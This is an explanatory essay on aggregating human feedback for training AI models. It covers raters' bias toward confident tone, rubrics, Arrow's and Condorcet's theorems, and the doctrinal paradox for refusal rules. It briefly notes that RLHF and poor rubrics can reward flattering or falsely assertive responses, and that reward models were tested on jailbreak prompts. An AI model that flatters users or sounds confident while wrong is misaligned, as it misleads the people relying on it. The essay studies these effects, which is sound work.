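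| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged authoritative responses the most accurate of the three styles, while the researchers judged them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the differences they found between styles could be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large for that. A confident tone seems to have discouraged crowdworkers from looking for false statements, even though whether a response contains one is a factual question.

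People also rated confident responses higher for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good responses sound more confident. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated equally good. This suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

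The researchers also used the ten kinds of error on their checklist to predict overall scores from a separate group of raters. An unreasonable refusal lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This may be partly because the crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and an unreliable count makes errors look less important than they are. Later work on Chatbot Arena also found that voters tolerated all but severe errors. However, style doesn't always win people over, as Cheng and colleagues showed when they tested a friendly tone.

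### Required reasons and rubrics

If the company requires Daniel to give a reason, it can often tell which question he was answering. "It's warm and I'd enjoy reading it" is a reason for a preference, while "she has to decide by the morning" is a reason for a judgment about what an assistant should do. A reason can also expose a mistake, such as a belief that agents don't mind a slow opening.

But people can report only the reasons they are aware of. Hosking and colleagues doubt that raters' explanations fully reveal their biases, and a crowdworker who believed a response because it sounded confident probably wouldn't give that as the reason. Having to justify an answer may also change it, since raters could drop choices they would be embarrassed to defend.

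*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, uses HelpSteer3, a dataset of choices, scores and comments, to estimate how much written comments add to simple choices. The choices already held most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, and scores and comments added only a little. This is not surprising when the goal is to recover a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why a score was high or low and why raters disagreed, which a company needs to know to separate raters' errors from differences in taste.

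A rubric sets out in advance the separate criteria that a rater will score. The survey describes detailed scoring guidelines as a way to reduce differences between raters. Developers can also use the separate scores to see what went wrong with a response. However, earlier experiments showed that a badly written rubric can reward flattery.

Somebody also has to decide how the criteria combine. Suppose a rubric gives up to 5 points each for accuracy, clarity, completeness and safety. Response D, with its list of address-selling websites, might get 5, 5, 5 and 0. A short refusal that explains itself might get 5, 5, 0 and 5. Both total 15, so an assistant that helps the stalker does as well as one that refuses. If safety counts three times, the refusal wins by 25 to 15. The company could instead give a total of zero to any response that fails on safety, which expresses the judgment that no amount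 of clarity makes up for helping a stalker. (Combining several raters' answers on each criterion raises problems of its own.)

Raters also find it hard to judge each criterion separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a response less accurate or consistent. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then rate the individual criteria to match it.

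The checklist may in turn influence the overall impression. Some of Hosking and colleagues' raters gave an overall score after checking for errors, and others gave only the overall score. For almost every kind of error, the number of errors found was more closely related to the scores of the raters who had checked for them than to the other raters' scores. The researchers call this priming, meaning that the checklist made people weigh its items more heavily. Another possible explanation is that raters who checked for errors and disliked a response for some other reason marked it down on both the checklist and the overall score. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing both groups' scores with errors found by a third group.

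If priming is real, whether it is a problem depends on what the company wants to know. A checklist helps raters apply a standard by reminding them what it contains, but it distorts a survey of what people like, because ordinary users don't go through a list of errors before deciding whether they like a response. A company that wants both kinds of judgment could ask raters for their preferences before showing them the checklist.

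### What each format records

| Format | What it records | What it loses | Kind of input it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which one the rater puts first | How much better it is, and whether either is acceptable | Preferences, and judgments when at least one response is acceptable |
| Ranking of several responses | The order of the whole set | The same, and care and attention as the list grows | Preferences among many options |
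| Choice with "equal" or "no preference" | An order or a tie | Whether the tied responses are both good or both bad | Preferences |
| Choice plus a question about whether each response is acceptable | An order, and which side of the line each response falls on | Which rule an unacceptable response breaks | Judgments of appropriateness |
| Score for each response | How good the rater thinks it is | Small differences, and comparability between strict and lenient raters | Goodness-of-a-kind judgments, if the scale has defined points |
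| Yes-or-no check against a written rule | Whether the rater finds a violation | Differences in quality among responses that pass | Judgments under a policy |
| Rubric | A score on each criterion | Anything the criteria leave out | Goodness-of-a-kind judgments |
| Required reason | The considerations the rater is aware of | Influences he doesn't notice | Both, since it helps to show which one he gave |
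| Response rewritten by the rater | An example of what he thinks the assistant should say | How it compares with other good answers | Judgments about what an assistant should do |

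## What voting does with preferences and with judgments

Once the company has its raters' answers, it needs a rule for combining them. It can choose one openly or use whatever rule the reward model's training formula implies. The same rule can combine either preferences or judgments, but what a win shows, and what the company owes the raters who lost, depend on which the raters gave.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

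With only two responses, the company can take the majority's choice. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. It works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, and treats both options alike. The fourth condition is that when an option gains support, the result never moves away from that option, and a tie becomes a win for it.

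With three responses, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the novelist could also receive response E, which corrects her spelling and offers no opinion. Daniel likes the flattering response A best, then the frank response B, then E. Priya likes B best, then E, then A. A third rater, Marta, likes E best and prefers praise to criticism, so she puts A second and B last. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to E, and two prefer E to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

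The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the company holds a vote between two of the responses and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A reward model can't represent the cycle. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than E, and E a higher score than A. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes best by giving all three the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

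If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, they produce a cycle in 12 cases out of 216, or about 6%. The chance rises with the number of responses, and Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that it approaches certainty even with three raters. But such figures depend on how people's rankings are distributed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. (They can't occur if the options lie along one scale and everyone prefers options closer to her favourite.)

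Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule for combining rankings would do better. He proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all of these demands:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- The result's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
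- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on pairs meets all of Arrow's demands except the one that rules out cycles. Arrow's theorem applies to any rankings, including rankings by appropriateness, but its demands are not equally reasonable for preferences and judgments. For example, letting one rater's tastes always prevail would be unfair to the others, but it would be sensible for the company to follow a rater it knew always judged correctly.

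### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose 100 raters rank the three responses by how much they like them. Sixty rank A first, then B, then E. The other 40 rank B first, then E, then A.

| Response | Raters who prefer it to A | to B | to E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flattering) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (frank) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| E (spelling only) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

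The last column is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. B wins under it, although 60 of the 100 raters put A first.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that Bradley–Terry reward learning ranks responses in this order if the company has unlimited comparisons, compares every pair equally often, and lets the reward model give each response any score. Mathematicians had proved closely related results long before RLHF.

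In Halpern and colleagues' proof, the scores fit the data as well as possible, so no small change to response A's score can reduce the training loss. This is true only if A's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted average, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for E. With these scores, the formula predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B and 78% will choose A over E. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so both predictions are wrong, although their average is correct. A company that trusted the reward model would believe that 58% of raters prefer the frank response to the flattering one, when only 40% do.

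The Borda count violates Arrow's condition about pairs, since A would beat B by 60 to 40 if E were removed. Near-copies can also change the result, and language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If the company adds three paraphrases of A, and raters keep their preferences and are indifferent between the four versions, A's average is 54% and B's is 52%, so A leads again.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 who want A falsely rank E above B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

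Actual training departs from the ideal. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that developers may oversample some kinds of response, such as long ones, and that different groups of raters may label different pairs. Either practice would change the effective voting rule. The chapter also says that the Borda result requires the Bradley–Terry formula to describe people's preferences correctly, but Halpern and colleagues' proof doesn't assume this.

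Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns reward learning into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and E none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues recommend the Copeland rule because whenever one response beats every other by majority, the rule ranks it first.

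They add that most comparisons get only one label anyway, which they think helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But a single rater drawn from the 100 would choose A over B only 60% of the time, so a response that wins every single-label comparison may not be the one most people prefer.

### When people simply want different things

If the raters reported preferences, a high Borda score means that a randomly chosen rater is likely to prefer the response to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses. Everyone in the example ranks B first or second, so B is a reasonable compromise if the company must send everyone the same reply. The usual criticism is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

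A response can score highly without doing people the most good. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most of its users come from richer families and would rather read something else. After the developer trains it on users' choices, the chatbot mentions the grant less often.

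Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grant and 20%, the poorer students, gain 10 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does good overall. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4, but users would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

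Comparisons do recover that ranking, provided that each person's departures from the average behave like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for every response (with a mild further assumption about its shape). The Pell Grant example violates this condition because a small group cares a great deal about one particular piece of information.

A company could weight votes by what each person has at stake. The 20 low-income students in every 100 would have a combined weight of 200, against 80 for the rest. When there are two options, weighting votes this way maximises total welfare, whereas an unweighted majority is sure to do so only if everyone has the same amount at stake. But the company would have to find out how much each person stands to gain or lose, and people could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever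 has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Now suppose the company asks raters whether response A breaks its written rule against false praise. Each vote is a judgment and may be evidence about the answer. Condorcet worked out when a majority is better evidence than one person. In his theorem, one of two answers is correct, whatever the vote turns out to be. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, p is above one half, and one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

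P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The probability rises with n and approaches 1.

If three voters each independently have a 0.6 chance of being right, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one voter. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%.

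If competence is 0.4, the same sum gives 0.288 + 0.064, so three voters are right only 35.2% of the time, and 101 voters about 2% of the time. Hiring more raters makes the verdict worse if each is more likely to be wrong than right. (Votes on several linked questions bring a separate problem, since the majorities can contradict one another.)

A version of the theorem also covers questions with more than two answers. If each voter has a 40% chance of picking the right answer and a 30% chance of picking each of two wrong ones, the most popular answer in a very large group is almost certainly right, even though most voters are wrong.

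None of this applies to Daniel's liking for A, because there is no correct answer for him to have a 60% chance of finding.

### Shared errors and unequal competence

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes how shared evidence, ways of thinking or working conditions can make votes correlated, even in a secret ballot. For example, the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked most of the factual errors in responses with an authoritative tone.

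Suppose a quarter of the responses have a feature that misleads people, so that each rater is right 30% of the time on those and 70% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 60% of the time on average. A majority of three raters is right 64.2% of the time, almost as often as before. But a majority of 101 raters is right only about 75% of the time, instead of 98%, and adding more raters wouldn't raise the figure above 75%, because a large majority is nearly always wrong on the misleading responses.

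The theorem's two main conditions therefore conflict. On misleading responses alone, raters may err independently, but their competence is below one half. Across all responses, their average competence is above one half, but their errors are no longer independent. A more recent theorem requires only that raters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but they don't become infallible.

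Raters also differ in competence. If their errors are independent, both answers are equally likely at the start and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule gives each person this weight:

w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

If someone is right with probability p, her vote multiplies the odds of the answer she chose by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so her vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A literary agent who is right 90% of the time about whether a chapter deserves its praise gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the agent outweighs five such raters but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets zero. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the company should count her vote for the other side.

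If the agent and two of these raters vote, the majority is right 79% of the time, less often than the agent alone. To weight votes by competence, the company must first estimate each voter's competence, and people disagree about who is competent to judge an assistant's behaviour. When votes express preferences, the corresponding weight is each person's stake rather than her expertise.

### What a 60 to 40 split means

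Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 60 choose A. If the question has a right answer and each rater independently had a 60% chance of finding it, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. The other 40 almost certainly made a mistake, so the company can reasonably train on A and has no reason to give them what they voted for. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, for example, the assistant shouldn't give the wrong dose in 40% of conversations just because 40% of raters picked it.

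The tally alone doesn't support that confidence. Raters with a competence of 0.4 would also typically split 60 to 40, with the majority wrong. The company needs another reason to believe its raters are better than chance.

If 60% of people want one response and 40% want another, neither group is mistaken. A larger sample would measure the split more precisely, but the minority would still get a response they didn't want. Choosing the majority's response disappoints fewer people, which is a reason to choose it. But the minority still has a claim, and a company that records only the winning response discards that claim.

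Here the company has options that would make no sense for the medicine. It can let users choose, give different people different responses, or look for a compromise. Xiao and colleagues propose that an assistant's responses should occur in proportion to people's preferences where possible, and that training should be fair to subgroups. According to their analysis, RLHF meets the first standard but not the second.

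A split vote can also reflect both errors and conflicting interests. Suppose users say which of two responses, A or B, served their own interests better, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If 75% are better off with A and 25% with B, 52.5% of all users will correctly choose A and 7.5% will choose it by mistake, giving A 60% of the vote. The errors make users' interests look more evenly divided than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems for such votes, in which each person judges what is good for her and the majority tends to find what is good for most people. These theorems treat the users' errors as noise, but the other 25% are still better off with B.

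### Telling error from conflict

A company could ask the same people the same question twice to see whether a 60–40 split comes from random errors or fixed tastes. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, a rater gives the same answer both times in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If the split reflects fixed tastes, nearly everyone repeats their first answer. Re-asking therefore detects carelessness and fatigue but not stable mistakes, since a rater who believes that literary agents enjoy four pages of backstory will judge the chapter the same way next week. People may also remember their first answer, and real tastes can change with mood.

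The company can find stable mistakes more easily if it asks people for their reasons, corrects any false beliefs and then asks the question again. But people may invent reasons after they have answered, and someone who has given a false reason in public may defend it out of pride.

Even a unanimous choice can rest on errors that can be seen only by looking at people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. At least one of them is wrong about what will happen, even though they agree to fight.

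Breaking the votes down by group gives a further clue. Suppose 54 of the 60 raters who have never submitted a manuscript choose A, but only 6 of the 40 who have. The total is again 60 out of 100, but random carelessness is very unlikely to produce such a large difference between the groups. Writers who have dealt with agents may want something different from a reader's report, or they may know more about what helps, or both. The pattern therefore shows that the disagreement is systematic, but not whether the groups want different things. The company can find such a pattern only if it has recorded the characteristic that separates the groups.

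Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users rate explanatory notes on posts, infers such divisions from the ratings themselves. The model that Stanford presents is, in slightly simplified notation:

rating = μ + a + b + p·q + noise

In this formula, μ is the overall average, a is how generous the rater is, and b is how good the note is. The term p·q is high when the rater's political outlook matches the note's slant. The system selects notes with a high b, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree. A company could use the same method to find responses that people rate highly whatever their outlook. But people who disagree politically can share a mistake, and a response that matters a lot to a few poor students might never win broad support.

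Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden disagreement without information about the raters. They used reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from unrecorded factors, such as who the rater was or which question she answered.

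They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. The lower r² for the combined data showed that raters had been answering two different questions.

The mixture also had practical consequences, which the researchers measured by testing reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases. When the researchers instead judged each response by the low end of its range of scores, the best version made this mistake in 13% of cases and lost little accuracy on helpfulness.

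That caution makes sense when a low score may be a sign of danger. If it only means that some people dislike a joke, the same method would push the assistant toward jokes that offend no one's taste. The company can't tell from a low r² which situation it is in. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include differences in taste, irrational choices and different readings of the instructions, and they recommend that developers read the disputed responses themselves.

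### Whether jury theorems apply to appropriateness

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann write that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. Moral sceptics such as Mackie and Ayer would deny that basic moral questions have objectively correct answers.

But the theorems don't require moral facts independent of all human opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society has constructed is enough, as long as it exists before the vote. The company's rule against false praise is such a standard once the company has adopted it. If the company votes to create the rule, and no earlier standard settles what it should say, the majority can't be right or wrong.

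Vague questions cause more trouble in practice. The encyclopedia's example is a presidential election, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy people's preferences. The question "Which response is better?" is vague in the same way, so the company can't apply the theorem until it says what "better" means.

A question can also have a right answer that the available evidence doesn't settle. Raters who judge whether frank criticism will help the novelist don't know how she will take it, and adding more raters doesn't supply that information. Very specific questions are hard too. People may reliably notice that a response violates a long policy but usually be wrong about exactly which rules it breaks.

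The most serious difficulty is the raters' competence. The company can check their answers about whether agents dislike backstory by asking agents. It has no similar way to check whether honesty should take priority over comfort, so even if that question has a correct answer, the company can't tell whether its raters find it more than half the time. On some questions they probably don't, as when eight of ten raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope. Someone who believes in moral facts therefore can't assume that the majority has found them.

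If the company has already written the rule, it can at least compare raters' verdicts on sample cases with those of people who have studied the rule closely, and use the theorem if the raters do well. If it is still choosing the rule, it may have to defend a majority vote on May's grounds, that the vote treated everyone equally. That defence justifies acting on the result, but it doesn't show that the 40 in the minority were wrong.

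## The doctrinal paradox in AI feedback

Each vote described so far settled a single question, but a rule for an assistant often has several conditions. A company can ask raters about each condition and work out the verdict from their answers, or ask them for the verdict directly. The two methods can produce opposite verdicts even when every rater applies the rule correctly.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, found this problem in courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant must pay damages if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge finds that both conditions hold. Another finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. If the court votes on each condition, both pass by two to one and the defendant has to pay. If it votes only on whether he should pay, he wins by two to one.

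Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. The contract case is invented, but *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes a real one, Arizona v. Fulminante, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a confession was coerced and whether it had affected the trial's outcome. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that review panels, regulators and many other groups face the same problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. A year later he and Christian List proved that it can also arise under procedures other than majority voting.

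### A refusal rule with two conditions

Suppose a company decides that its assistant should refuse a request when two conditions both hold, and only then:

- P: answering would materially help someone do serious harm.
- Q: people can't easily find the help elsewhere.

A man asks how to disable the carbon monoxide alarms in a block of flats without alerting the residents. Daniel thinks both conditions hold, because the answer could lead to harm and the steps aren't available elsewhere. Priya agrees about the harm but believes the manufacturer's manual explains the steps. Marta can't find the steps anywhere, but thinks the building's backup alarms would still wake everyone.

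| Rater | P: serious harm | Q: hard to find elsewhere | Should the assistant refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priya | Yes | No | No |
| Marta | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each condition and derives the verdict from the results. Both conditions pass, so the assistant should refuse. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each rater reaches a verdict privately and the group votes only on the verdicts. Most verdicts favor answering, so the assistant should answer.

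A company that uses a rubric and takes a majority vote on each criterion would therefore reward the assistant for refusing. If the company instead shows the same three raters a refusal and a full answer and asks which one the same rule requires, two choose the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer then scores ln(2/1), or 0.69, higher than the refusal, so the company would reward the assistant for answering.

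The mismatch can be much larger in a bigger group. Suppose that out of 101 raters, 50 accept only P, 50 accept only Q and one accepts both. Each condition passes by 51 to 50, so the rubric requires a refusal that 100 of the raters oppose. With three conditions, the rubric can require a refusal that nobody favours. This happens if each of three raters rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, because every condition then passes by two to one.

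### Rules that any one fault breaks

Under many policies, by contrast, a single fault is enough for a violation. Suppose that in feedback on a user's work, the company forbids false praise, unfounded predictions, and silence about serious problems. Daniel objects to the praise in response A, the flattering reply to the novelist. Priya objects to the prediction that agents will compete for the chapter, and Marta objects to the silence about the backstory. Each thinks the reply is otherwise fine.

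All three raters conclude that reply A breaks the policy, but each fault gets only one vote out of three. Under a rubric that takes the majority on each fault, no fault would get a majority, so A would pass.

The form of the rule determines the direction of the mismatch. When a rule calls for refusal only if two conditions both hold, voting on each condition separately can add refusals compared with voting on the verdict, but never remove one, because a majority that accepts both conditions also gives each one a majority. When any one fault breaks the rule, voting on each fault separately can only remove violations, because if most raters see the same fault, most raters also find a violation.

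The paradox doesn't explain why factual questions produced more violations than direct verdicts in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers applied the if-then rule to each labeller separately. If they had first taken the majority answer on each feature, the factual questions would have produced the same number of violations or fewer.

### Why a better voting method doesn't solve it

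The obvious response is to replace majority voting with something cleverer. List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 rules out a large class of replacements. As List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states it, the theorem applies when a group must judge P, Q and a proposition that links them, such as "P and Q", "P or Q" or "if P then Q". No method then meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method accepts every combination of answers in which each rater is consistent and answers every question.
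- Collective rationality: the group's answers are also consistent and complete.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the raters' answers to that question, and the same standard applies to every question.
- Anonymity: all raters count equally.

The alarm case is enough to prove the result for three raters. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many votes it has, and the same rule must apply to every proposition, including negations such as "not P". When P has two votes, "not P" has one, and the group must accept exactly one of them. So the group must either accept all propositions with two votes and reject those with one, or do the reverse.

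If the group accepts propositions that get two votes, it accepts P and Q but rejects refusal, which contradicts the rule. The only other possibility is that it accepts propositions with one vote and rejects those with two. It then accepts refusal on Daniel's vote alone but rejects P, which also contradicts the rule.

The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose two of five raters accept both conditions, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and one accepts neither. P and Q have three votes each and refusal has two, so the same contradiction follows whether three votes win or two do. With an even number of raters, half can accept P and half reject it. The method must then treat P and "not P" alike, so it can't accept exactly one of them.

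Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) argues that it has technical advantages but no moral standing, because it ignores what the propositions mean. A company might sensibly require stronger agreement to declare that an answer could kill people than to declare that a manual is online. It might also think that raters' views about P and Q should affect the group's verdict on refusal. Giving up anonymity does not help, because under a later version of the theorem the only methods left are dictatorships, in which one fixed rater's answers always prevail.

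### The connection with Arrow's theorem

Rankings can be rewritten as judgments. Daniel ranked the flattering response A above the frank response B, and B above the spelling-only response E, so he accepts three propositions: A is better than B, B is better than E, and A is better than E. Of these, Marta, who ranked the responses E, A, B, accepts only that A is better than B. Priya, who ranked them B, E, A, accepts only that B is better than E.

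Their answers show the same pattern as the alarm table. Majorities accept that A is better than B and that B is better than E, but deny that A is better than E. Condorcet's voting cycle is therefore one case of inconsistent majority judgments. The requirement that rankings contain no cycles has the same role here as the company's refusal rule.

List describes a result he published with Franz Dietrich in 2007 that has Arrow's theorem as a special case. It keeps only the first half of systematicity, which says that the group's answer to each question depends only on the raters' answers to that question. It also requires the group to accept whatever all the raters accept. If the propositions have close enough logical links, only dictatorships meet these requirements along with universal domain and collective rationality. Rankings of three or more options have such links, so the result applies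 to them and gives Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. The 2002 theorem doesn't yield Arrow's because it assumes more about the voting method.

The propositions in the refusal rule are less tightly linked than those in a ranking, which gives the company an option that Arrow's theorem excludes for rankings. In a ranking, a no to one proposition forces a yes to another, because if A isn't better than B, then B is better than A (ignoring ties). Under the refusal rule, a no never forces a yes, so the company could accept each of P, Q and refusal only when every rater accepts it, and otherwise record a no. The results never conflict, because every rater accepts refusal exactly when every rater accepts both conditions.

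The drawback is that a single rater can block any refusal. The company can't avoid this by reversing the default and accepting whatever at least one rater accepts, because Priya and Marta would then establish both conditions between them, though neither wanted a refusal. For the policy on feedback, only the strict default works, under which a fault or a violation counts if any rater sees it. The structure of the rule, not the company's attitude to risk, determines which default is consistent.

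The paradox can also arise with numerical scores. Suppose raters estimate the chance that someone will misuse an answer and the number of people who would then be hurt, and multiply the two to get the expected number of victims. Daniel says 10% and 20 people, Priya 40% and 5, and Marta 20% and 50, so their expected numbers are 2, 2 and 10. The median chance is 20% and the median number hurt is 20, which implies 4 victims, but the median of the raters' own results is 2. If the company refuses when the expected number is above 3, it will refuse if it multiplies the medians and answer if it uses the median of the results.

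Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that this difficulty is general. When three or more judgments constrain one another, no method can do all of the following: accept any consistent estimates, always return consistent results, treat raters and competing sets of estimates equally, settle each quantity separately, and keep the group's result when another rater comes to agree with it. They still think the median performs reasonably well overall, partly because no rater can pull it toward her own estimate by exaggerating.

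### Ways out and what they cost

The premise-based procedure drops the requirement that the group's verdict depend only on raters' verdicts. It is consistent whenever the conditions are logically independent, and it makes the group's reasons public. Bovens and Rabinowicz write in *Democracy and Argument* that public reasons matter to Pettit because people can contest a decision by questioning its reasons. If an AI refuses a request on the ground that the instructions are hard to find, the user could reply with a link to the manual.

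The result depends on how someone divides the rule into conditions. Suppose "serious harm" means death or lasting injury. Daniel expects a death, Priya expects lasting injuries but no deaths, and Marta expects neither. If they vote on serious harm as one question, it passes two to one. If the rubric lists death and lasting injury separately, each gets only one vote, and the group finds no serious harm. Whoever drafts the rubric can therefore change the verdict without changing the rule or any rater's opinion. Bovens and Rabinowicz treat this kind of instability as an unsolved problem for the procedure.

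Raters can also vote strategically. Priya thinks the assistant should answer the question about alarms. If she expects both conditions to pass, she can falsely deny that the answer would help someone do serious harm, and P then fails by two to one. She can't gain by lying under the conclusion-based procedure, because an honest vote on the verdict is already the most she can do for the outcome she thinks is right.

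The conclusion-based procedure, however, leaves the group without an agreed reason for its decision. The company learns that most raters think the AI should answer, but not whether it should tell users that the harm is unlikely or that the information is public. It also can't tell from the votes whether a rater applied the rule or ignored Q and refused whatever sounded dangerous.

A company can instead rank the questions by priority, vote on them in order, and accept whatever the earlier results imply. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes one such procedure, by Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir, in which the group votes on a question only if earlier results haven't settled it. If the group considers P first, then Q, then refusal, the assistant refuses. If it considers refusal first, then P, then Q, it rejects refusal and accepts P, which forces it to reject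 Q. The group then holds that the instructions are easy to find, although two of the three raters think they aren't. An order is easiest to defend when some questions have higher standing, as constitutional questions do in law. Otherwise, whoever sets the order may control the result.

Another approach is to compromise with a distance-based rule, which picks the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual answers. In the alarm case, adopting Daniel's answers overrules four, two of Priya's and two of Marta's. Adopting Priya's or Marta's also overrules four, and saying no to everything overrules five. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie between one refusal and two different reasons for answering. If the company counts the verdict twice because it matters more, the total for Daniel's set rises to six and the totals for Priya's and Marta's rise to five, so the assistant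 answers. The raters' answers don't show how much the verdict should count.

Supermajorities avoid contradictions by leaving some questions undecided. Under the refusal rule, the group can't contradict itself if it accepts a proposition only with more than two thirds of the votes. A contradiction would need three such majorities, for P, for Q and against refusal. Three majorities that large share at least one member, who would have to hold contradictory opinions. But suppose that 34 of 100 raters accept both conditions, 33 accept only P and 33 accept only Q. P and Q each pass with 67 votes, while the 66 votes against refusal are too few. The group has accepted both conditions but reached no verdict on refusal, and the assistant still has to respond to the man.

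The threshold rises with the number of conditions. List gives it as (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions that is contradictory as a whole but consistent if any one is removed. For the three faults in feedback, k is 4, because "there is a violation" contradicts the three propositions that each fault is absent. The group therefore needs more than three quarters. For a policy with 57 rules, the number that Liao and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, k would be 58 and the group would need more than 98.3%.

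Raters could also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If each rater's probabilities are coherent, their average is too. If we treat the alarm answers as certainties, the averages are 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for both together. These are consistent because two conditions can each be likely without being likely to hold together. The company can then refuse when the probability of both is high enough to justify risking a mistaken refusal. But Daniel can shift an average by exaggerating, and raters may find it hard to estimate the probability that an answer would materially help.

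### Which procedure is right more often

If the conditions have correct answers, the company can compare the two main procedures by accuracy. Suppose each of three raters has an 80% chance of being right about each condition, and all their errors are independent. The majority is right about any one condition with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

When both conditions hold, the assistant should refuse. The premise-based procedure leads to refusal only if the majority is right about both conditions, which has probability 0.896² = 0.803. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a rater votes for refusal only if she is right about both conditions, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. A majority of raters votes for refusal with probability 0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.705.

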